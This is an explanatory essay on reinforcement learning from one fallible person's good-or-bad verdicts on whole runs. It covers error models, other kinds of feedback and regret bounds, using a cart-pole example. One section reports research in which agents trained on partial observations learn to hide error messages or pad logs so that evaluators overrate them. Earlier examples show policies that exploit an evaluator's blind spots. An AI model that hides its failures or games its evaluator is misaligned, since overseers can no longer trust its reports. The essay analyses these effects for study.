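# Training control policies from one person's good-or-bad judgements of whole trajectories, when the person makes mistakes

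## What it means to learn from good-or-bad verdicts on whole runs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Someone has to write the function that computes the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to do this well. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, give the example of a robot that folds a pile of clothes. It is unclear what reward each arm movement should get, but anyone can look at the pile afterwards and see whether the clothes are folded.

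Suppose the agent's only feedback comes from a person who watches each complete run and calls it good or bad, sometimes wrongly. Judging runs requires much less of the person than writing a reward function or performing the task. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares people who guide agents to a sports coach, who typically cannot match the athlete's performance but often gives useful feedback.

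Take a cart on a short track, with a pole that hangs from a hinge on the cart. A motor pushes the cart left or right, and the task is to swing the pole up and then balance it. The agent sets the motor's force twenty times a second and a run lasts ten seconds, so a run contains 200 actions. The person means to call a run good if the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical for the whole of the last three seconds, and bad otherwise. In practice they call one bad run in ten good, and one good run in five bad. (The task is a standard one in control research; the numbers are only illustrative.)

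### A decision process without a reward

The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the cart, a state is four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and angular velocity), an action is a force, and physics determines T. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, borrow the notation MDP\R for a decision process without a reward function. The person's labels have to take the place of that function.

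A policy π is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. It is usually a neural network. One complete run of the policy produces a trajectory, also called an episode, τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H), where H is the number of steps, here 200. A segment is a series of consecutive steps in a trajectory, such as two seconds of the cart's motion.

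An ordinary reward attaches to one state and one action, and the agent maximises the sum. A verdict attaches to the whole trajectory τ and may not split into contributions from each step. Chatterji and colleagues do not assume that it does, and they note that the best policy may then have to consider the history as well as the current state. With one second left, the agent cannot tell from the cart's four numbers whether the pole was upright a second ago, but the verdict depends on it.

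Training repeats the same cycle many times:

1. The agent runs its current policy from start to finish and records the trajectory.
2. The person watches the run.
3. The person answers with one bit, y = 1 for good or y = 0 for bad.
4. A learning algorithm changes the policy so that runs of the kind that earned a "good" become more likely.

The label is the agent's only information about the goal. The person gives no score or reason, and does not point to the moment where things went wrong. Working out which of the 200 actions were responsible for the label is called credit assignment.

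The algorithm in step 4 can adjust the policy directly, or it can first fit a reward model, a function that scores individual states and actions, and then run ordinary reinforcement learning on those scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward model lets the agent keep practising with runs that nobody has labelled, so the person need not be present the whole time.

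### True labels, error rates and the objective

The true label, y*, is the label the evaluator would give if they judged the trajectory by the intended standard without error. Nobody observes y* directly when the evaluator is a real person, so many experiments use a scripted evaluator, a program that computes y* from a hidden reward function and then deliberately gets some labels wrong. Researchers can then check the result against the truth.

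Two numbers describe the errors. The false-positive rate p is the probability that the evaluator calls a truly bad trajectory good. The false-negative rate q is the probability that the evaluator calls a truly good trajectory bad. For the cart:

| | Evaluator answers "good" | Evaluator answers "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly good run | 1 − q = 0.8 | q = 0.2 |
| Truly bad run | p = 0.1 | 1 − p = 0.9 |

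An evaluator's mistakes are described by two rates, one for false positives and one for false negatives, because a lenient evaluator and a harsh one can make equally many mistakes and still mislead the agent in different ways. This description is also used outside control research. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) uses a vision model to judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer, and treats that model as a noisy channel for a binary reward. The paper builds on earlier work that gave the two kinds of error separate rates.

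Now let J(π) be the probability that a run of policy π is truly good. The probability that the evaluator answers "good" is then

Pr(y = 1) = (1 − q) · J(π) + p · (1 − J(π)) = p + (1 − p − q) · J(π).

The factor 1 − p − q, the label signal, is the difference between the rates at which good runs and bad runs receive a "good" verdict. For the cart it is 0.7. A policy that never gets the pole up still gets "good" verdicts on 10% of its runs, and a perfect policy gets them on only 80%. If the agent improves from 50% truly good runs to 60%, the share of "good" verdicts rises by only seven points, from 45% to 52%.

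When the signal is zero, the labels carry no information. This happens when an evaluator flips a coin (p = q = 0.5), but also when p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, because the evaluator then answers "good" nine times in ten whatever the cart does. If p + q exceeds 1, the signal is negative, and an agent that treats the labels as correct learns to fail.

The reliability of a "good" label also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose that early in training 10 runs in 100 are truly good, and that the person labels 8 of them "good" on average, along with 9 of the 90 bad runs. The person has then judged 89 of the 100 runs correctly, but 9 of the 17 "good" labels are wrong.

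The objective is to maximise J(π), the probability that a trajectory is truly good, rather than Pr(y = 1), the probability that the evaluator calls it good. If p and q are the same for every run and the signal is positive, the same policy maximises both, because the formula above rises steadily with J(π).

Mistaken verdicts can favor a worse policy when some bad runs fool the person more easily than others. Suppose the person calls 80% of balanced runs and 10% of plain failures good. Policy A balances the pole in 60% of runs and fails plainly in the rest, so the person calls 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52% of its runs good. Policy B balances the pole in only 30% of runs. In the other 70%, it swings the pole quickly through vertical just as the run ends, and the person calls 60% of those runs good. B therefore gets good verdicts on 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 66% of its runs, and an agent trained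 to maximize good verdicts would choose it over A.

In Chatterji and colleagues' setup, the learner maximises the expected number of "successes". A success is defined as a label of 1, and there is no separate true label. This makes sense if the verdict itself is the goal, but when the evaluator is fallible, the verdict is only evidence about the goal.

### What other kinds of feedback cost, and what they convey

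*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts feedback along nine dimensions, two of which matter most here. A judgement can be absolute (about one piece of behaviour) or relative (comparing several), and it can cover a single state, a segment, an episode or the agent's behaviour in general. A good-or-bad verdict on a whole run is absolute and covers an episode.

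In the older tradition, a person judges each action separately. In TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a trainer watches the agent live and signals approval or disapproval of what it has just done, for instance by pressing a button. The agent learns to predict these signals and takes whichever action it expects the trainer to approve of most. It does not plan ahead, because the trainer is supposed to have already considered the long-term effects, so the trainer does most of the credit assignment.

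Labelling each action requires constant attention at the agent's own pace. Knox and Stone judged that several seconds between actions leave enough time to label each one, and that several actions per second are too many. The cart takes twenty actions per second. People also react late. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives a typical delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so the cart is 4 to 16 actions further on by the time a button press arrives. Labelling a recording removes the time pressure, but it is still tedious. *RoDiF* (2026), which trains policies from comparisons, describes labels for individual actions as laborious and labels for whole trajectories as more viable.

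Approval of a single action is also ambiguous. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people praise an action for being better than what the agent currently tends to do, so a mediocre move can earn praise early in training and disapproval later. Their algorithm, COACH, treats feedback this way. *Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, instead treats feedback as a statement about whether the action was the best one available. Its method, Advise, takes "right" or "wrong" labels on single actions and assumes that they are correct with some fixed probability. It was tested with a simulated teacher, and the agent also received an ordinary reward. A binary label can therefore apply to a single decision rather than a whole trajectory, as it does in Advise. TAMER and COACH also attach the person's signal to individual decisions.

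Another option is to ask for a numerical score for the whole run. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) have a teacher score full trajectories from 0 to 10. Each new score ranks a run against every run scored before it, so 100 scores yield 4,950 ordered pairs, less any ties. The teacher has to use the scale consistently, which is hard, so their interface shows relevant earlier runs next to the new one and lets the teacher correct old scores. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) prefers binary labels because fine-grained scores require a rater who understands the task well and can measure behaviour objectively, whereas an ordinary person can say good or bad.

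Ratings in a few named classes fall in between. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a person sees one segment at a time and assigns it a class, on a scale such as "very bad" to "very good". The method allows as few as two classes, "bad" and "good", so the verdict studied here is the smallest possible rating scale, applied to a whole run rather than to one segment. A rating in n classes carries at most log₂ n bits, which is about 2.3 bits for five classes and one bit for two.

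Pairwise comparison became the common choice after *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors saw two clips of one to two seconds each and said which was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on the answers. The average answer took 3 to 5 seconds, and an experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. In large part because the clips were short, the team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work on whole trajectories, with less than ten times the human time.

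Whole runs take longer to judge than short clips. Watching 1,000 runs of the cart at normal speed takes 2 hours and 47 minutes, not counting the time to enter verdicts. But a two-second clip of the cart may be close to meaningless, because the agent has to swing the pole back and forth to get it up, and a good backswing looks like a move away from the goal. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which longer pieces of behaviour give the person more context but leave the agent with more credit assignment to do.

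Sources disagree about whether people find it easier to compare two runs or to rate one. Kaufmann and colleagues hold that comparisons are generally easier, partly because the second clip supplies a baseline, whereas someone who judges runs one at a time has to remember the standard. But participants in White and colleagues' study found ratings less demanding and less frustrating than comparisons. These views may be compatible. Christiano and colleagues also found comparisons easier in some domains, but they were contrasting them with numerical scores, and picking one of a few classes is simpler than picking a number. Comparisons also get harder when the two options are close. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) notes that people may answer more noisily when they are indifferent. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), the human annotator could answer "I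 can't tell", and 1,064 comparisons of simulated drone trajectories produced 1,000 usable labels.

Someone who compares two failed runs of the cart can prefer one or call them equal, but cannot answer that both are bad. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) makes the same point. An agent trained only on comparisons can keep improving without any sign of whether it has reached what the person would accept. White and colleagues object that a comparison yields only a single bit. This objection is weaker, because a good-or-bad verdict also yields only one bit, and a comparison at least draws on two runs.

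Verdicts have the opposite gap, since they don't rank runs that receive the same label. Chatterji and colleagues call their once-per-episode label an even weaker form of feedback than preferences. Early in training, for example, if the pole never comes near vertical, an accurate evaluator labels every run "bad". The agent then cannot tell from the verdicts that a run in which the pole reached the horizontal was better than one in which the cart never moved, though a person comparing the two would easily pick the first.

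## How evaluators get a trajectory wrong

The rates p and q describe how often an evaluator errs, but not on which trajectories. An evaluator with p = 0.1 might pass one failure in ten at random, or might always pass one kind of failure and catch the others. Researchers who want to simulate an evaluator, or correct for an evaluator's errors, therefore need an error model, which is a formula for the probability that the evaluator calls a given trajectory good.

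Several of the formulas used to simulate an evaluator's mistakes come from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for pairwise comparisons. Its scripted evaluator adds up the hidden reward over each of two segments and prefers the segment with the larger sum. *B-Pref* makes this evaluator fallible in five ways, one at a time, to isolate the effect of each. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapts all five to good-or-bad verdicts on single segments. Its scripted evaluator gives each 50-step segment of simulated walking or running a score S between 0 and 1, and calls the segment good if S is above a threshold η of 0.5. The same formulas work for a whole trajectory if S scores the whole run.

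| Error | Comparing two segments | Judging one segment (mild / strong setting) |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental flip | 10% of answers | 10% / 20% of verdicts |
| Random choice near the borderline | β = 1 | β = 1 / β = 0.5 |
| Short sight | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.9 / γ = 0.85 |
| Skipped label | when both segments earn too little | 10% / 25%, at random |
| Undecided label | when the two sums are close | when S is within 0.1 / 0.2 of η |

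Kim and colleagues applied one of the five errors, chosen at random, to each label. This changed 16% of the labels in the mild setting and 28% in the strong one. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) also uses scripted comparisons of segments, but it applies all five errors to every query.

### Random flips

In the simplest model, the evaluator reaches the right judgement and then gives the opposite answer with probability ε:

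Pr(y ≠ y*) = ε.

This makes p and q equal, so the label signal is 1 − 2ε. The model suits slips such as pressing the wrong button. It assumes that every run is equally easy to get wrong and that a mistake on one run doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. These errors average out over repeated judgements. A person with ε = 0.1 who judged the same run three times and took the majority verdict would be wrong only 2.8% of the time.

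*Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) reports a test with a simulated teacher that gave binary labels to single actions. Learning from these labels alone converged completely at error rates below 0.5 and failed at 0.5, where the labels carry no information. However, the agent received a label at every step, so it had far more labels to average over than it would with one judgement per trajectory.

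Separate rates p and q allow for lenient and harsh evaluators. Among truly bad runs the errors are still random, so a near miss is no more likely to pass than a plain failure. As the cart example showed, the reliability of a "good" label also depends on J, the share of truly good runs. In general, the share of "good" labels that are right is

(1 − q)J / [(1 − q)J + p(1 − J)].

With the cart's evaluator (p = 0.1, q = 0.2), this gives:

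| Truly good runs | "Good" labels that are right | "Bad" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 / 0.17 = 47% | 0.81 / 0.83 = 98% |
| 80% | 0.64 / 0.66 = 97% | 0.18 / 0.34 = 53% |

Early in training, a "bad" verdict is nearly always right, while a "good" verdict is right about half the time. Late in training the reverse is true, even though the person judges exactly as before.

Measured error rates for people vary widely. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) puts them at 5% to 10% for comparisons of video-game clips. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) cites an earlier study that found rates of 12% to 37% for comparisons. In *MENTOR* (2024), people and a script disagreed on 10% to 20% of queries about simulated tasks. A disagreement with a script is not always a mistake, because the person may be using a standard that the hidden reward does not capture.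 None of these figures is for judgements of whole trajectories.

### Errors near the borderline

People presumably confuse a near miss with a narrow success more often than they confuse a disaster with a triumph. Kim and colleagues' formula for this is a logistic curve,

Pr(y = 1) = σ(β(S − η)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A run whose score S equals the threshold η has an even chance of passing, and the chance rises smoothly with the score. The constant β sets how steeply it rises. At β = 0 the evaluator passes every run with probability 1/2, and as β grows the evaluator approaches perfect accuracy. Lee and colleagues' version for comparisons, known as the Bradley–Terry model, has the same form but replaces S − η with the difference between two segments' summed rewards.

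For the cart, a natural score is how far the pole stayed inside the 12-degree limit during the last three seconds. Suppose β is 0.5 per degree. The evaluator then passes a run 99% of the time if the pole strays at most 2 degrees from vertical, and 73% of the time if it strays 10 degrees. A run that reaches 14 degrees is a failure, but the evaluator still passes it 27% of the time. The evaluator almost never passes a run in which the pole falls over. The false-positive rate therefore now depends on the agent as well as the evaluator. It is 27% for an agent whose failures all reach 14 degrees and close to zero for one whose failures are all falls.

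These mistakes can mislead training even though a better run always has a better chance of passing. A policy that lets the pole stray to 13 degrees in every run never meets the 12-degree limit for success, yet it earns a "good" verdict 38% of the time. A second policy keeps the pole within 2 degrees in 35% of its runs and drops it in the rest, and it earns "good" only 35% of the time. If training prefers the first policy, that is a failure only if the person really cares about the 12-degree limit and didn't just choose it for convenience.

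The effect of β depends on the scale of the score. In Kim and colleagues' setup, S cannot exceed 1, so with β = 1 even a perfect segment passes with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. Their borderline error is therefore close to a coin flip for every segment. It applies to a fifth of the labels and reverses at least 38% of those, which accounts for nearly half of the 16% of labels changed in the mild setting.

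A logistic curve also implies that people almost never err on clear cases. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic and assumed that, however clear the comparison, the person answers at random 10% of the time. Applied to verdicts, with c as the chance of a random answer, the formula becomes

Pr(y = 1) = (1 − c) · σ(β(S − η)) + c/2.

An evaluator who answers at random with probability c = 0.1 has at least a 5% chance of misjudging any run, because half of the random answers are right by luck. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues do not explain their choice of 10%, and estimates c from data on human comparisons.

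### Short-sighted judging

An evaluator may remember the end of a run better than its beginning. Lee and colleagues model this by replacing the plain sum of rewards over H steps with a weighted one,

Σₜ γ^(H−t) · r(sₜ, aₜ), with γ below 1,

so that the last step has weight 1 and each earlier step has a little less weight than the one after it. For verdicts, Kim and colleagues weight the features behind S in the same way and compare the result with the usual threshold. In their 50-step segments the last ten steps should make up 20% of the judgement. With γ = 0.9 they make up 65%, and with γ = 0.85 they make up 80%.

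The same γ has a much stronger effect on longer pieces of behaviour. On a 200-step run of the cart, γ = 0.9 puts more than half of the weight on the last seven actions, about a third of a second. The person meant to require three seconds of balance, but a pole that swings through vertical just as the run ends would look fine to them. *Crowd-PrefRL* uses milder values, between 0.98 and 1, for its simulated users. At 0.98, the last quarter of the cart's run would still carry 65% of the weight.

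Unlike random flips, errors from short-sightedness can't be corrected by having the person judge the trajectory again. The formula is deterministic, so a trajectory misjudged once is misjudged every time, and a majority vote among people who are short-sighted in the same way repeats the error.

### Skipped and undecided labels

Sometimes the evaluator gives no verdict. Lee and colleagues' scripted evaluator discards a comparison if neither segment reaches a minimum reward, since a person may see no point in choosing between two useless segments. It calls the two equal if their summed rewards are close. The discard rule does not apply to single runs, because the evaluator can label a run with nothing good in it as bad. Kim and colleagues instead delete labels at random with a fixed probability, and record a label of 0.5 when S is close to the threshold.

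Removing labels at random leaves less data but does not bias what remains. People probably don't skip labels at random, though. Someone who gets bored with failures might label every good run but only half of the bad ones. If 10 runs in 100 are good, the learner then receives 10 good runs and 45 bad ones, so the success rate appears to be 18% rather than 10%.

Missing labels seem to do less harm than wrong ones. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) used simulated advice on single actions, and separately varied how often the teacher gave advice and how often the advice was right. The agent's reward depended heavily on the advice's accuracy but little on its frequency. Giving poor advice more often slightly lowered the reward. Lee and colleagues also found that wrong answers often impaired learning, while skipped and tied answers did little harm.

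### Standards that move

All of the formulas so far keep the same threshold from the first run to the last. If the standard drifts, the threshold needs an index for time, so that the verdict on run k is

yₖ = 1 if S(τₖ) > ηₖ, and 0 otherwise.

*Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists accuracy, availability, delay and drift among the ways human feedback varies. None of the five B-Pref errors includes drift.

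*From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that people's judgements drift. Ninety online workers rated 100 three-second clips of a robot arm reaching for a button, each containing one action, and then rated the same clips again without being told they were repeats. Half answered "good" or "bad", and the other half gave scores from 0 to 10.

In a task that took half an hour, the binary group judged the same robot behaviour in two sessions and repeated their own answers 76.3% of the time on average. If the only errors were random flips, this would correspond to an error rate of about 14%. That figure misses any mistake that a worker made both times, and flips at a constant rate would not explain how individual workers' answers changed. For 15 of the 45 workers, the answers in the second session differed significantly from those in the first. Between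 sessions, 23 workers became more lenient, raising their share of "good" answers by more than five percentage points, while 10 became harsher and 12 stayed about the same.

The typical binary rater's answers differed significantly from those of 58% of the other raters, so an error rate measured on one person may poorly predict another's.

Scores were less repeatable if they had to match exactly (25.2%), but 77.7% of repeated scores fell within two points of each other on the 11-point scale. Scores spread evenly at random would come that close about 40% of the time, and coin-flip verdicts would match 50% of the time, so scores were no less repeatable than verdicts here after accounting for chance. Yu and colleagues also trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's feedback. Raw scores did no better than binary labels. But after a filter sorted each worker's scores into positive and negative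 groups and weighted them by how clearly they belonged there, the scores beat binary labels by an average of 4.22 on a task where returns ranged from −50 to 14.

Standards can also change because the agent improves. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people praise improvement, based on an experiment in which online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. The dog then behaved as described for two scripted runs. In the third run, all three groups saw the same "alright" behaviour, a detour around the green squares. After each step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

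The first step of the third run was identical for everyone. Workers whose dog had been bad gave it 9.8 on average (median 24), those whose dog had been alright gave it −18.3 (median −23.5), and those whose dog had been good gave it −10.8 (median −18). The "bad" group differed significantly from both other groups, but those two did not differ significantly from each other. Individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations above 20 in all three groups. Workers gave numerical feedback on single steps, so applying the result to verdicts on whole runs requires an extra assumption, though it seems a natural one.

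A simple version of such a standard sets ηₖ to the average score of the agent's recent runs. Roughly half of the runs then pass at every stage of training, so the share of "good" verdicts no longer shows whether the agent is improving. Verdicts from different stages also contradict each other. The first run in which the cart holds the pole up for one second earns a "good", but an identical run a thousand runs later earns a "bad". MacGlashan and colleagues regard this kind of feedback as useful because it keeps pushing the agent to improve on its current policy. But it does harm when a learner pools old and new verdicts as if the evaluator had applied the same standard to both.

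People's judgements may also depend on what they believe about the agent's abilities. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare pairs of videos of a simulated car, one driving faster and one more cautiously. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive safely, another had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had seen neither. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people per group). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the third, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. Like the dog experiment, this result suggests that people judge partly by what they expect the agent to do next, but I would not build an error model on it alone.

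### What the evaluator cannot see

A careful person with a fixed standard can still err if part of the run is out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an evaluator who compares trajectories but sees only an observation o of each one, such as a log file or a video from one angle. The evaluator has a belief B(τ′ | o), the probability that the full trajectory was τ′ given what was visible, and judges the run by its expected return under that belief:

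G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | o) · G(τ′), summed over all possible trajectories τ′.

Here G is the true return, and G_obs measures how good a trajectory looks to the evaluator. Standard training on such comparisons maximises the average of G_obs. Lang and colleagues compare the resulting policy with a truly optimal policy that looks less good to the evaluator. They prove that if the resulting policy is not truly optimal, it must show at least one of two problems, which they call deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the policy's trajectories by more on average than the optimal policy's. In overjustification, the policy has a lower true return than the optimal policy, but the evaluator underestimates its trajectories by less. The proof assumes that the same trajectory always produces the same observation.

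In one example of deceptive inflation, a software agent has to install two packages and can hide error messages. If the log contains nothing about the second package, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely prefers this log to one that shows an error, so training produces an agent that hides errors. Overjustification appears in a similar task where a successful installation leaves no message. A sceptical evaluator assumes that nothing happened, so the agent learns to print long logs that the evaluator would rather not read.

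Lang and colleagues tested both tasks with a synthetic evaluator. With standard training, the learner chose a suboptimal action in all four cases they tried. When they gave it the evaluator's exact beliefs, it chose the best action in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the learner could not tell from the comparisons how much the evaluator minded the suppression.

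Real evaluators neither know the agent's policy nor reason perfectly. If they did both, they could work out how often a clean log hides a failure, and the problem would disappear. Short clips can cause similar trouble. Christiano and colleagues suspected that clips from the Atari game Q*bert confused their raters, and the agent trained on that feedback did not get past the first level.

When the person can only answer good or bad, they can make this kind of error every time. Suppose they pass any run that is more likely good than bad, given what they saw. If they think 70% of the runs that look a certain way are good, they pass all of them, including every failure that looks that way, so p is 1 for those failures.

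The blind spot does not have to be so large to reverse the order of two policies. Take policy A from the earlier cart example, which truly succeeds in 60% of its runs and earns a "good" verdict on 52%. This time, let policy B succeed in 40% of its runs, with many of its failures outside the camera's view, which raises p from 0.1 to 0.4. With q still at 0.2, the person calls

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 56%

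of its runs good, and training prefers B. This happens as soon as p for B's failures exceeds one third. The label signal for B is still 0.4, so verdicts on B's runs do distinguish its successes from its failures. They just cannot be compared with verdicts on A's.

Collecting more labels makes the problem worse. With 100 labels per policy, A still comes out ahead by luck about a quarter of the time, but with 10,000 per policy it almost never does.

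### When the error model is itself wrong

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object that the B-Pref errors are based on neither research into cognitive biases nor human data. They argue that a realistic model has to vary with the person and the setting, and change over time. The evidence from Yu and colleagues supports the claims that errors vary between people and over time. But a model that varies in all these ways is hard to fit to one good-or-bad judgement per trajectory, so it matters how much harm a simpler, slightly wrong model does.

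Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how errors in the assumed model of a person affect rewards inferred from demonstrations, where the person performs the task instead of judging it. They first show that, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes in every state, yet for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. They do this by placing the small differences in behaviour exactly on the actions that appear in the data.

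Their second result is that the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average divergence between the true human and the model. This requires the log-probability of each action to be a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters, which roughly means that an action cannot become less likely and then more likely again as a parameter keeps increasing. In grid worlds and a simulated lunar landing game, with both artificial biases and real human demonstrations, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward.

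Hong and colleagues consider the bad case unlikely in practice, because nothing makes a person's errors fall on exactly the actions in the data. That argument is reasonable for a fixed set of demonstrations, but less reassuring when an agent generates its own runs and trains on a person's verdicts about them, since each failure wrongly judged good makes similar failures more common in the next batch.

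## How much one label per run can teach

Even an evaluator who never made a mistake would give the learner only one bit per run. This section covers how much a learner could get from such labels, as background for what mistakes do to training. The theorems assume that the learner knows the kind of formula that produced the labels, but not some of its parameters, and they bound the number of runs it needs. None of them relies on labels from people.

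Most of the theorems measure a learner by its regret, the total amount by which its policies fall short of the best policy over N runs. If regret grows in proportion to √N, the average shortfall per run shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the learner needs four times as many runs to halve it.

### Credit assignment with a summed reward

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) starts with an easier problem than learning from good-or-bad verdicts. Each state–action pair has a hidden reward, and after each run the learner knows which states it visited, which actions it took, and a noisy total of the rewards.

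When the learner sees each run's total reward, credit assignment amounts to solving linear equations. Suppose each run has four steps and there are only two state–action pairs, a and b. One run contains a three times and b once, and its total is 5. Another contains a once and b three times, and its total is 7. The only rewards that fit both totals are 1 for a and 2 for b, so the learner can work out both rewards without seeing either on its own.

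With noise and many pairs, least squares does the same job. Let xₖ be the vector that counts how often run k visited each pair, and let Vₖ be the run's total. The estimated rewards are

r̂ = (Σ xₖxₖᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σ xₖVₖ,

where λ is a small constant that makes sure the inverse exists. If two pairs always occur in the same proportion, no number of runs can separate them, so the learner has to vary its behaviour on purpose.

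Efroni and colleagues' learner chooses the policy that maximizes predicted total reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. When it knows the transition probabilities, its regret is at most about |S||A|H√N, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and H is the number of steps. (All the bounds here leave out constants and logarithms.) Finding that policy is computationally hard. A faster variant, based on Thompson sampling, adds random noise to the estimated rewards and plans as if the noisy rewards were the true ones. Its regret is at most about (|S||A|)^(3/2)·H√N.

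So a learner can cope with feedback that arrives only at the end of a run if it explores deliberately. Efroni and colleagues warn that plain policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from the totals, can need exponentially more runs as H grows when good behaviour is hard to find by chance.

### From a sum to a single bit

Chatterji and colleagues replace the total with a verdict. They describe each trajectory by a list of d numbers, its features φ(τ), which the learner can compute. For the cart these might include the pole's largest angle during the last three seconds and the share of the run that the pole spent above the horizontal. An unknown list of weights w* turns the features into a score z = w*·φ(τ), and the evaluator answers "good" with probability

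Pr(y = 1 | τ) = σ(w*·φ(τ)).

Here σ is the logistic curve used earlier for errors near the borderline, with z in place of β(S − η). The theory also assumes finite sets of states and actions, a feature vector of length at most 1, and a weight vector of length at most B, a bound the learner knows. Every score therefore lies between −B and B.

Before each run, the algorithm does the following:

1. It fits the weights to all past labels by logistic regression.
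2. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting what followed each state and action.
3. It assigns every possible trajectory an optimistic value: the fitted probability of a "good" label plus a bonus for unfamiliar features (this sum is capped at 1), plus a further bonus for rarely tried actions.
4. It picks the policy whose trajectories have the highest expected value under the estimated transitions.

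The bonus for unfamiliar features is

√κ · cₜ · √(φᵀ Σₜ⁻¹ φ), with Σₜ = κI + the sum of φφᵀ over all past runs.

Here cₜ is a confidence factor, always above 1, that grows slowly with the number of runs. The constant κ is the largest possible value of 1/σ′(z), where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. It can be as large as e^B + e^(−B) + 2, so it grows exponentially with B.

To see what κ does, suppose the learner has made t runs, all with the same feature vector of length 1. Another run of that kind gets a bonus of cₜ√(κ/(κ + t)), while a run whose length-1 feature vector is at right angles to the others gets the full cₜ. The learner therefore treats the unfamiliar kind as a certain success. If it tries that kind and gets bad labels, the bonus shrinks, but not noticeably until after about κ tries.

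Chatterji and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret is at most about

[H√((H + |S|)|S||A|) + H² + √(κd)·(d³ + B^(3/2))] · √N,

plus a term that does not grow with N. Regret here means missed "good" labels. For comparison, the best possible regret with a reward after every step is about √(H|S||A|N).

The bound proves that learning from one bit per run is possible, but it is far too loose to predict how many labels a person would have to give. If each of the cart's four state variables is divided into ten bins and the motor has three settings, giving every combination of state, action and time step its own feature takes six million features, and the bound contains d³, where d is the number of features. Even with five well-chosen features and B = 4, the term with κ alone is about 2,200√N. Regret cannot exceed N, so the bound is uninformative until about five million runs.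 Watching that many runs would take more than a year and a half, even continuously.

Step 4 is also computationally difficult because the best policy may depend on the history of the run, even when the score is a plain sum over steps. Suppose one decision remains. The safe action adds nothing to the score, and the risky one adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. With a score of +2 so far, playing safe gives an 88% chance of a "good" label and gambling gives 74%. With a score of −2, playing safe gives 12% and gambling gives 26%. To maximize the chance of a "good" label, the learner should play safe when ahead and gamble when behind. It therefore has to keep track of the score, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run.

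Chatterji and colleagues give a version that avoids this search, but it requires the features to be sums over steps, with the contributions of different steps at right angles to each other. It also requires a policy that can produce a reasonable amount of every combination of features. On run t this version follows a purely exploratory policy with probability 1/t^(1/3), which is still 10% after 1,000 runs. Its regret grows as N^(2/3), so halving the average shortfall takes eight times as many runs instead of four. The cart's standard does not fit this version well, because "within 12 degrees for the whole of the last three seconds" is not a sum over steps.

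### Why labels on clear cases teach so little

The exponential constant κ comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve, whose slope at score z is σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). This slope is also the Fisher information about the score in one label. If n runs have the same score, estimating it from their labels gives a standard error of about 1/√(n·σ′(z)).

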